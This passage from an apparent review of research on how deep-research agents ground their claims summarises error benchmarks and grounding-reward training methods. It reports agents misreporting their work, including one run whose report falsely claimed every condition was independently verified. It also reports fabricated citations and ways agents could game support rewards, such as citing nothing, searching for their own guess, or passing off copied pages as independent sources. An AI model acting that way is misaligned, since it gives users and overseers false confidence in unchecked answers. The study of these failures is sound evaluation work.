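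Each unit then goes through checks for four types of error:

- *Grounding* errors are claims without proper support. The evaluator first compares a claim in the report with the documents it cites. If they do not support it, the evaluator searches everything the agent retrieved. Support found there makes the claim a misattribution, and otherwise it counts as a fabrication.
- *Noise-induced* errors are failures to use relevant evidence that the agent had retrieved.
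- *Intent* errors are actions that depart from the question, or conditions in the question that no action addressed.
- *Propagation* errors are actions that rest on an earlier unsupported claim.

"Fabrication" is too harsh a word for what the test detects, because it includes true statements that the agent recalled from parametric memory, like the birthplace in *missing*. Claims made during the research can also pass without a supporting document if they count as common knowledge or as reasonable reflections on earlier findings.

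The noise score groups the retrieved passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance. If the agent ignores a group of $S$ passages with rank $R$ but uses $N$ lower-ranked groups, the penalty is $SN/R$. For example, ignoring a second-ranked group of three passages while using four less relevant groups gives a penalty of $3 \times 4/2 = 6$. The score is the sum of these penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum, so it ranges from 0 to 1 but is not a proportion.

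Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial agents and one open-source agent from Salesforce on 100 questions. The table gives the main rates.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Both together | Noise score | Conditions ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 0.31 | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 0.39 | 18.4% |
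| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 0.24 | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | 0.48 | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 0.10 | 28.5% |

Four commercial agents had almost the same share of unsupported claims, about 22%, but the types of error differed. About two-thirds of OpenAI's unsupported claims were fabrications, while about two-thirds of Salesforce's were misattributions, where the evidence was in the agent's documents but not at the link it cited.

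These rates are higher than users should expect on ordinary questions, because Zhan and colleagues selected 75 of the 100 questions on which two open-source agents had made the most errors. The other 25 questions have no answer.

The noise results suggest agents favour repeated information. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. This would fit *EchoSpec*, in which extra copies of a false claim made agents more likely to adopt it. But part of the gap could arise because a group counts as used if the evaluator links any one of its passages to a claim, which gives large groups more chances to count.

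The evaluator combines an entailment model with an LLM judge. It was right on 95.2% of claims from FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 87.3% of claims from a scientific set. Two annotators also reviewed about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 other runs, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.83. They used their agreed labels to revise the evaluator's prompts over three rounds, and the share of units with a discrepancy fell from 71% to 46% and then to 4%. The same 20 runs seem to have been used for both revision and testing, so the evaluator probably makes more errors on new runs.

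### Questions with no answer

Zhan and colleagues made each unanswerable question by changing a detail, such as a date, in a solvable question so that nothing met all its conditions. They spent about 30 minutes checking each one by hand. The correct response is to report that there is no answer. Each agent tried every question twice and received credit if either attempt was right.

The table gives counts out of 25 unanswerable and 25 answerable questions. Zhan and colleagues publish how many of the 50 questions each agent declined, and the last column is that total minus the unanswerable questions the agent declined.

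| Agent | Unanswerable, declined | Answerable, correct | Answerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Qwen | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Grok | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Salesforce | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Perplexity declined more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, although Zhan and colleagues conclude that only Perplexity and OpenAI could tell the two types apart. Salesforce declined 20 of each, so its high score on unanswerable questions reflects a general tendency to decline. Qwen had the largest gap in favor of declining unanswerable questions, but with 25 questions of each type, that gap could easily be due to chance.

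Declining an answerable question is not necessarily a fault, because the agent may have searched and found nothing. Gemini and Grok are more worrying for a user because they answered nearly every question that had no answer.

### How an unsupported claim becomes evidence

Later steps in a long run build on earlier ones. In DeepHalluBench, only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions were based on an earlier unsupported claim, but this measure leaves out claims that repeat or extend such a claim. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traced both the repeated and the extended claims.

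The researchers collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, which add tools and instructions to existing models. They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work towards one local goal, such as finding a candidate or checking a date. Two language models picked out spans that might be harmful, and experts checked these against the full record. A span is harmful if the agent makes, relies on or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the answer. A failed search or a guess that the agent later drops does not count.

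Harmful spans occurred in 97.3% of runs with a wrong answer and 36.9% of runs with a correct one. Since the overall rate was 67.7%, about half the runs must have been correct, and about 18% of all runs had both a correct answer and a harmful span. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct would give those runs full credit.

The errors rarely arose during search. Experts marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as harmful, compared with 60.5% of spans where the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of spans where it wrote the final answer. The agents mostly erred by treating a possibility as settled.

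One run produced a correct answer but a misleading account of how it was checked. The question asked for the title of an essay by a historian who had later given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. The main agent passed the search to a second agent, which reported that Alexis Peri matched and had given seven such talks. The record contains no searches by the second agent that support this, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the count and added that it had confirmed other details, including Peri's education. The final report included a claim that every condition had been verified independently, which would have given a reader false confidence in the checks behind the answer.

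From these runs Wang, Feng and colleagues built TELBench, a test of whether a model can find the harmful spans. It has 1,000 runs with about 12 spans each, and every run contains at least one error. Their own method, DRIFT, follows claims through the run in stages:

1. One model lists the claims that matter to the answer. For each, it records where the claim first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it and which later spans reuse it.
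2. Another model looks for evidence and labels the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
3. Specialist checkers examine doubtful claims for particular faults, such as the wrong person or a miscalculation.
4. A final model marks the spans in which the agent commits to a badly supported claim, repeats it or puts it in the answer.

In the Peri run, the list would include the count of seven talks as an error in the second agent's report because it lacks support. The spans that repeat the count would also be errors.

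The table gives results on all 1,000 runs. F1 combines the share of flagged spans that were harmful with the share of harmful spans that the model flagged. The other score is the share of runs in which the model identified the earliest harmful span.

| Checking model | F1, simple prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, simple prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
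| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |

Following claims helps every model, but even with DRIFT the models miss the first error in at least three-quarters of runs. On the 400 hardest runs, the best result was 12%. In one of these failures, an agent looking for a snooker match settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the conditions, then later used the winner's career date to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most checkers noticed the mix-up but not the premature choice that led to it.

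Every test run in TELBench contains an error, so TELBench does not show how often a checker raises a false alarm on a run without errors. That rate matters to anyone who wants to use such a checker in training. Many checkers with a simple prompt flagged nothing in the Peri run, which suggests that its correct final answer made them less likely to flag errors.

### Where the citations get lost

Many research systems divide the work among several models. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked each model's output against its input in three open-source systems built on existing models: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

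A language model checks each sentence by looking for supporting passages in the input. If the passages do not fully support the sentence, it counts as a hallucination. If they do, the checker removes the uncited passages and tests the sentence again, to see whether the evaluated model relied on uncited material. It then tests whether the sentence has the citations it needs. This procedure assumes that the input was accurate, so it counts only the errors that each model adds. On 50 sentences, the checker's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62.

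Models that worked on one document at a time made few errors. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages extracted from single pages lost essential context, while 62.0% of the sentences summarising all the results of a search contained an error. AI-Q's researcher made errors in 70.8% of its sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. Each rate comes from at most 200 sentences, and the errors include missing citations as well as false statements.

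The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of those were hallucinations. The rest, nearly three-fifths of all errors, were citation mistakes, in which the orchestrator wrote something its notes supported but did not cite the evidence properly. A reader who follows the links cannot tell these statements from invented ones.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes, neither of which required training. They instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and they gave it extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. Citation recall rose by 5% and citation precision by 3 to 7 percentage points, with no loss in report quality.

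## What happens to support when agents are rewarded for it?

Researchers can also reward agents directly for supporting their answers. A program scores the support in every attempt, and training pushes the agent towards whatever that program accepts. If the same program also evaluates the trained agent, a higher score may mean that the agent uses its documents better, or only that it has learned what the program overlooks. A measure that was not used in training gives better evidence. *MedAgent-R1*, for example, used an entailment model for the reward but had GPT-5.5 and physicians judge the resulting claims. The table lists five other methods.

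| Method | What the program scores | How the score enters training |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Whether the reasoning uses the documents and contains the answer | Small bonuses on top of the outcome reward |
| Grounded Credit Assignment | Whether the retrieved documents contain the reference answer | Changes each token's credit by up to 10% |
| Proof-of-Use | Citations, reactions to damaged evidence, and agreement between answer and evidence | Rewards that give way to the outcome reward during training |
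| Search-G1 | The model's internal state, as a sign of whether it needed its documents | Bonuses for correct answers |
| Cross-source reward model | Whether the answer rests on independent sources and deals with conflicts | The only reward |

### Rewarding reasoning that uses the documents

VERITAS adds two bonuses to the Search-R1 reward. Zhou and colleagues set the reward for an attempt to

$$R = r_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{doc}} + 0.02\,r_{\text{ans}}.$$

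Here $r_{\text{EM}}$ is the usual exact match reward, $r_{\text{doc}}$ is the document-link score from the distilled model, and $r_{\text{ans}}$ is the answer-link score from the substring match. The reward gives the query link no weight because the agents already did well on it.

The bonuses are small because accuracy fell when the weights went above 0.05. In the Sydney Opera House example, *shown* earns 1.07 and *missing* probably earns 1.02, so an agent that fills the gap from memory keeps about 95% of the reward. Passing the document link raises the expected reward as much as a five-point higher chance of a correct answer. The agent trained on the outcome reward alone during its first pass through the training questions, and the bonuses then grew to full size over the next half pass.

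The table gives averages over the seven question sets for 7-billion-parameter agents.

| Reward | Exact match | Document link | Query link | Answer link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.846 | 0.808 |
| Outcome and document link | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.842 | 0.869 |
| Outcome and answer link | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.860 | 0.865 |
| Outcome and both links | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.856 | 0.870 |

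Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 14% on the document link, from 0.608 to 0.693, or 8.5 percentage points. The gains varied by dataset. With the document bonus alone, the score rose from 0.762 to 0.933 on NQ, but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which had the lowest starting score.

These document-link scores come from the same distilled model that gave the reward, but the agents with a single bonus offer a partial check. The agent with only the answer bonus was trained without the distilled model, yet it gained 4.4 points on the document link, half the gain from rewarding that link directly. Some of the improvement therefore does not come from training on that model's scores. The agent with only the document bonus gained 6.1 points on the answer link, slightly more than the agent rewarded for that link. Most of that gain came from the multi-hop sets,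 and the score fell on TriviaQA and PopQA. The query link, which had no bonus in any version, stayed about level.

The document bonus raised exact match on all seven sets, by 1.6 points on average. When Zhou and colleagues trained this version with three other random seeds, its average exact match was 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. The headline run was a little lucky, so about 1.3 points is a better estimate of the gain. The safest conclusion from a gain that small is that the bonuses did not reduce accuracy.

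### Extra credit for searches that find the answer

Liu and colleagues keep the outcome reward and change how GRPO shares out the credit. Their method, Grounded Credit Assignment, uses the containment test to find the first search that returned the reference answer. It then adjusts the credit of each part of the attempt by a fraction of that credit's size:

- Searches up to and including the first hit gain up to 5%, even if the final answer was wrong.
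- Later searches, and all searches in a correct attempt without a hit, lose up to 1% or 2%.
- An answer given after a hit gains up to 10% if it was correct and loses up to 10% if it was wrong.
- A correct answer without a hit loses up to 1%.

Wrong attempts without a hit keep their original credit. If the corpus does not seem to contain the answer, the algorithm excludes correct attempts without a hit from the update, because the agent had no evidence to find. Within these limits, credit changes more for tokens that helped when the model was unsure of them, and for tokens that did harm when the model was confident in them.

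We can apply this to the hardest case in the earlier example of five attempts at the opera house question, where both attempts that found nothing answered correctly from memory. The table shows the original credit and the largest change the method can make to it.

| Attempt | Original credit | Search tokens after the change | Answer tokens after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the passage, correct (two attempts) | +0.50 | +0.525 | +0.55 |
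| Found the passage, wrong (one attempt) | −2.00 | −1.90 | −2.20 |
| No evidence, correct (two attempts) | +0.50 | +0.49 | +0.495 |

The total credit for the searches that found the passage rises from −1.00 to −0.85, so the update still discourages them. A correct guess loses almost no credit. Liu and colleagues argue that such a small change can still matter because the extra credit for finding evidence is never negative, so it adds up over many groups, while the outcome credit partly cancels out.

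The measured effect is much larger than these numbers suggest.

| Measure (average over seven sets) | 3B, outcome only | 3B, new method | 30B, outcome only | 30B, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 37.4% | 43.1% | 46.3% | 52.6% |
| Hit rate | 45.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy given a hit | 66.0% | 66.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| Supported share | 76.9% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 94.1% |

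At 3 billion parameters, the agent retrieved the answer far more often but was no better at using it once found. Averaged over the sets, the number of correct answers that appeared in the documents rose from about 32 to 44 per 100 questions, while the number that did not fell from about 7 to 2. At 30 billion parameters, the supported share had little room to rise, and the agent got better at both searching and using what it found.

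The containment test is used both to guide training and to measure the supported share, so its weaknesses affect both. On NQ, the new method raised the hit rate by 7.4 points but correct answers after a hit by only 1.8 points. The additional hits may be on harder questions, or they may be stray matches that do not support the answer. The MuSiQue result is more convincing, because a model of this size knows almost none of the answers without searching. Exact match there rose from 12.1% to 18.7%, which would be hard to achieve without finding real evidence.

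Results also vary more between training runs than the published spread suggests. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.56 points in average exact match over three runs of their method. When they tested different strengths of the method, they halved all the coefficients in one run and the overall scale in another. These changes are equivalent under their formula, but exact match was 41.2% in the first run and 43.7% in the second. Multiplying the coefficients by 1.5 brought the agent back to the level of outcome-only training, with 36.9% exact match and a 44.4% hit rate. Multiplying the overall scale by 2.5, a larger increase, still gave 40.8% and 62.6%.

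This variation is too small to explain the 19-point gain in hit rate, particularly since a second outcome-only run, with one training setting changed, had a hit rate of 45.5%. But the method's advantage in accuracy could easily be a few points above or below 5.7.

### Rewarding dependence on the documents

The rewards in VERITAS and Grounded Credit Assignment are the same whether an agent took its answer from the retrieved documents or already knew it, because the two trajectories are identical. Two other methods try to reward agents for relying on the evidence by changing the documents during training.

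Proof-of-Use is the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose for tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes proper searches but does not depend on what they return. Each retrieved item carries an identifier. After every search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the identifiers of those it used. Training combines three rewards:

- The citation reward is +1 for a step whose statement has the right form, cites something only when the verdict is "yes", and cites only identifiers that exist. Any other step earns −1. The attempt earns the average, or 0 if the agent never searched.
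- The perturbation reward tests whether the verdict responds to the evidence. Suppose that the model gave "yes" a probability $q$, and gives it $q'$ after the program has degraded the supporting evidence. The step then earns $q - q'$, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7.
- The answer-support reward checks that the final answer is consistent with the retrieved evidence.

The step-by-step rewards dominate early in training, and the weight then shifts towards correct final answers.

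The perturbation reward depends on the agent's verdict about a passage, not on its answer. The agent in *already known* could call the passage on Utzon helpful, withdraw that verdict when the program damages the passage, and answer "Copenhagen" from memory both times. It would earn the full reward without any evidence dependence.

The perturbation reward also makes Ma and colleagues' blanking test less informative. The reward does something close to blanking results during training, so their agent had practised the behaviour that the test measures.

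Search-G1, the method of Cheng and colleagues, measures dependence on the answer itself but avoids rerunning the model for every attempt. It reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes internally at each token. The method works in rounds:

1. Researchers freeze a copy of the agent and have it answer a set of calibration questions without searching. This shows which questions it can answer from memory.
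2. For attempts that searched, they run their deletion test on the copy. This shows which answers change without the passages.
3. They fit two small classifiers to the hidden states. One predicts from the end of the prompt whether the model can answer without searching. The other predicts from the point just before the answer whether deleting the passages would change it.
4. Training uses these predictions as rewards for a while, and the researchers then repeat the process with the updated agent.

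Let $b$ be the predicted chance that the model can answer from memory and $d$ the predicted chance that its answer depends on the passages. Correct answers earn

$$r = 1 + \lambda\,d\,(1-b) - \eta\,c \ \text{ after a search,} \qquad r = 1 + \alpha\,b \ \text{ without one,}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers always earn less than correct ones.

If $\lambda = \alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, for example, a direct answer to a question that the model very probably knows ($b = 0.9$) earns 1.45, while searching twice and barely using the results ($d = 0.2$) earns 0.91. On a question that it probably does not know ($b = 0.1$), one search that the answer depends on ($d = 0.9$) earns about 1.41, and a lucky guess earns 1.05. The opera house question needs two searches, one for the architect and one for his birthplace, and the second lowers the agent's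 reward by 0.1 even though the question requires it.

A correct answer from memory can therefore earn the largest reward of all, although it gives users nothing to check.

Cheng and colleagues checked the result with their replacement test, which is similar but not identical to the deletion test used for the reward. On NQ, 3.4% of a 3-billion-parameter agent's answers stayed unchanged, compared with 4.9% for their version of Search-R1. The difference is small, and selection could explain part of it. When an agent learns to answer familiar questions without searching, those questions drop out of the test, and they are the ones on which its answer would have stayed the same.

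In a human audit that was not part of the reward, annotators judged that the documents supported 84.2% of Search-G1's correct answers. Across all audited questions, 36.0% of its answers were both correct and supported, against 35.5% for an agent rewarded by a GPT-5 judge, and the intervals overlap. Search-G1 therefore did about as well without the cost of calling a large model for its reward, but the audit does not show that reading hidden states produces better-supported answers than asking a judge.

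### Rewarding independent sources

An answer can cite several pages that all copy one another. If two websites repeat the same encyclopaedia entry on Utzon, citing both gives a user no more reason to believe that he was born in Copenhagen than citing one. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, from October 2026, builds a reward around this problem. A judge applies up to six checks to an answer, in order:

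1. The main claim cites an existing document on the right topic.
2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. Those documents trace back to at least two independent origins.
4. If the documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer states an agreement without exaggerating it, or attributes a disagreement to the sources involved.
6. Where there is a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, date and consistency.

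An answer's label is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes every check that applies. The labels describe how an answer relates to the documents, not whether it is true.

The researchers first applied the checks to 256 trajectories from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, whose answers had all passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the agent cited several pages that did not provide independent support, and in another 12.5% it missed a conflict between documents. Only 33.2% passed every check. The data come from one service and are mostly in Chinese, so the rates may not apply to other agents.

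Very few real trajectories reached the later checks, so the researchers constructed examples from real questions and retrieved documents. They added documents where they needed a conflict or a second origin, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen point. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed the intended result for 1,718 of 1,856 constructed test examples. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then judged them separately, and human experts decided which to keep. The final benchmark has 1,160 trajectories. Both models agreed with the intended result for 692 of them, and only one model agreed for the other 468.

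Small reward models were trained on a separate set of 4,607 constructed trajectories, which break down into 17,477 single checks. The models first learned to imitate a larger model's explanations, limited to those that reached the right verdict, and were then trained using GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the exact label for 38.3% of the benchmark before training and 83.9% after. The best model without this training, the much larger GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6%. The trained model was weakest at judging whether an answer exaggerates what its sources agree on, the check closest to an ordinary test of support.

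The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, using this reward model as the only source of reward. The question, the query and the retrieved documents were fixed, so the model learned only to write answers. A label of $y$ gave a reward of $(y-1)/6$, with no reward for correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged one answer to each of 512 other questions before and after training.

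| Label | First failure | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | Sources not independent | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | Conflict missed | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | Sources combined or attributed badly | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | Conflict weighed badly | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | None | 25 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers with labels 5 to 7 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. Much of this improvement came from agents learning to cite at all. Before training, 36% of answers failed the first check, and afterwards 4% did. Among answers that passed it, the average rose from 3.88 to 4.32. If training had only reduced failures at the first check, without changing the distribution of labels among answers that passed, the overall average would have risen to about 3.77, roughly two-thirds of the actual improvement.

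The rest appears to come from the model using its sources better, since the share of labels 5 to 7 also rose among answers with a valid citation, from 30% to 42%. A less accurate reward model produced a smaller gain, with a share of labels 5 to 7 about ten points lower.

The gains appear when the judge is Gemini, which did not supply the training reward. But Gemini applied the same instructions as the reward model, so a flaw in the definition of the six checks would affect both. Gemini also helped select the benchmark examples. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so they claim no gain in it, and they advise using the labels alongside a test of correctness.

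### Earning the reward without better support

Training can raise a support score without helping users. When Zhou and colleagues gave the document bonus from the first training step, the document-link score reached 0.766, compared with 0.697 when the bonus was delayed, but exact match was only 0.433. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the agent learned to get a high score and stopped exploring ways to find answers.

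The results also allow a more favorable interpretation, because 0.433 is no worse than the 0.431 from outcome-only training. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent with the early bonus scored 0.595 on the document link, against 0.354 for the agent with the delayed bonus, and the two were about equally accurate (0.429 and 0.423). The early-bonus agent's reasoning may really have followed the documents more closely. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a judge that wasn't used to compute the reward.

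Other rewards have loopholes in their definitions. The citation reward in Proof-of-Use gives +1 to a step in which the agent calls the results unhelpful and cites nothing, so an agent that always does this earns the maximum citation reward even when the documents are useful. The perturbation and answer-support rewards have to discourage this.

An agent can game the containment test in Grounded Credit Assignment in a different way, by searching for its guess. If it suspects Utzon came from Copenhagen, it can search for "Utzon Copenhagen" and will probably retrieve a passage containing the city's name. The test then counts the search as having found the evidence, even if the passage says only that he studied there. Searching for a guess is also a sensible way to verify it, so the test would need to account for what the passage says to distinguish a passage that confirms the guess from one that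 only contains the word.

Reward models can also learn shortcuts, which an agent would then exploit. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* reports that in early versions of its constructed examples, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter identified 90.5% of the planted documents with no false positives. Those documents determined whether an answer failed on independence or conflict, so a reward model could have spotted them and ignored their content. After the researchers matched the planted documents to the surrounding ones, the rule identified none.

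About 81% of the early examples of badly weighed conflicts between sources used emphatic wording. A reward model trained on these might have taught agents to sound cautious without weighing the sources any better, so the researchers rewrote the examples in a neutral tone.

The paper describes one planned direct check for gaming in the trained agent but reports no result from it. If all the supporting documents for a question come from one origin, no truthful answer can get a label above 3. Any higher label then means that the judge made a mistake or that the agent has learned to present copies as independent confirmation. Answers with a label of 4 or more rose from 161 to 316 out of 512, and it is unknown how many of them have a higher label than their documents allow.
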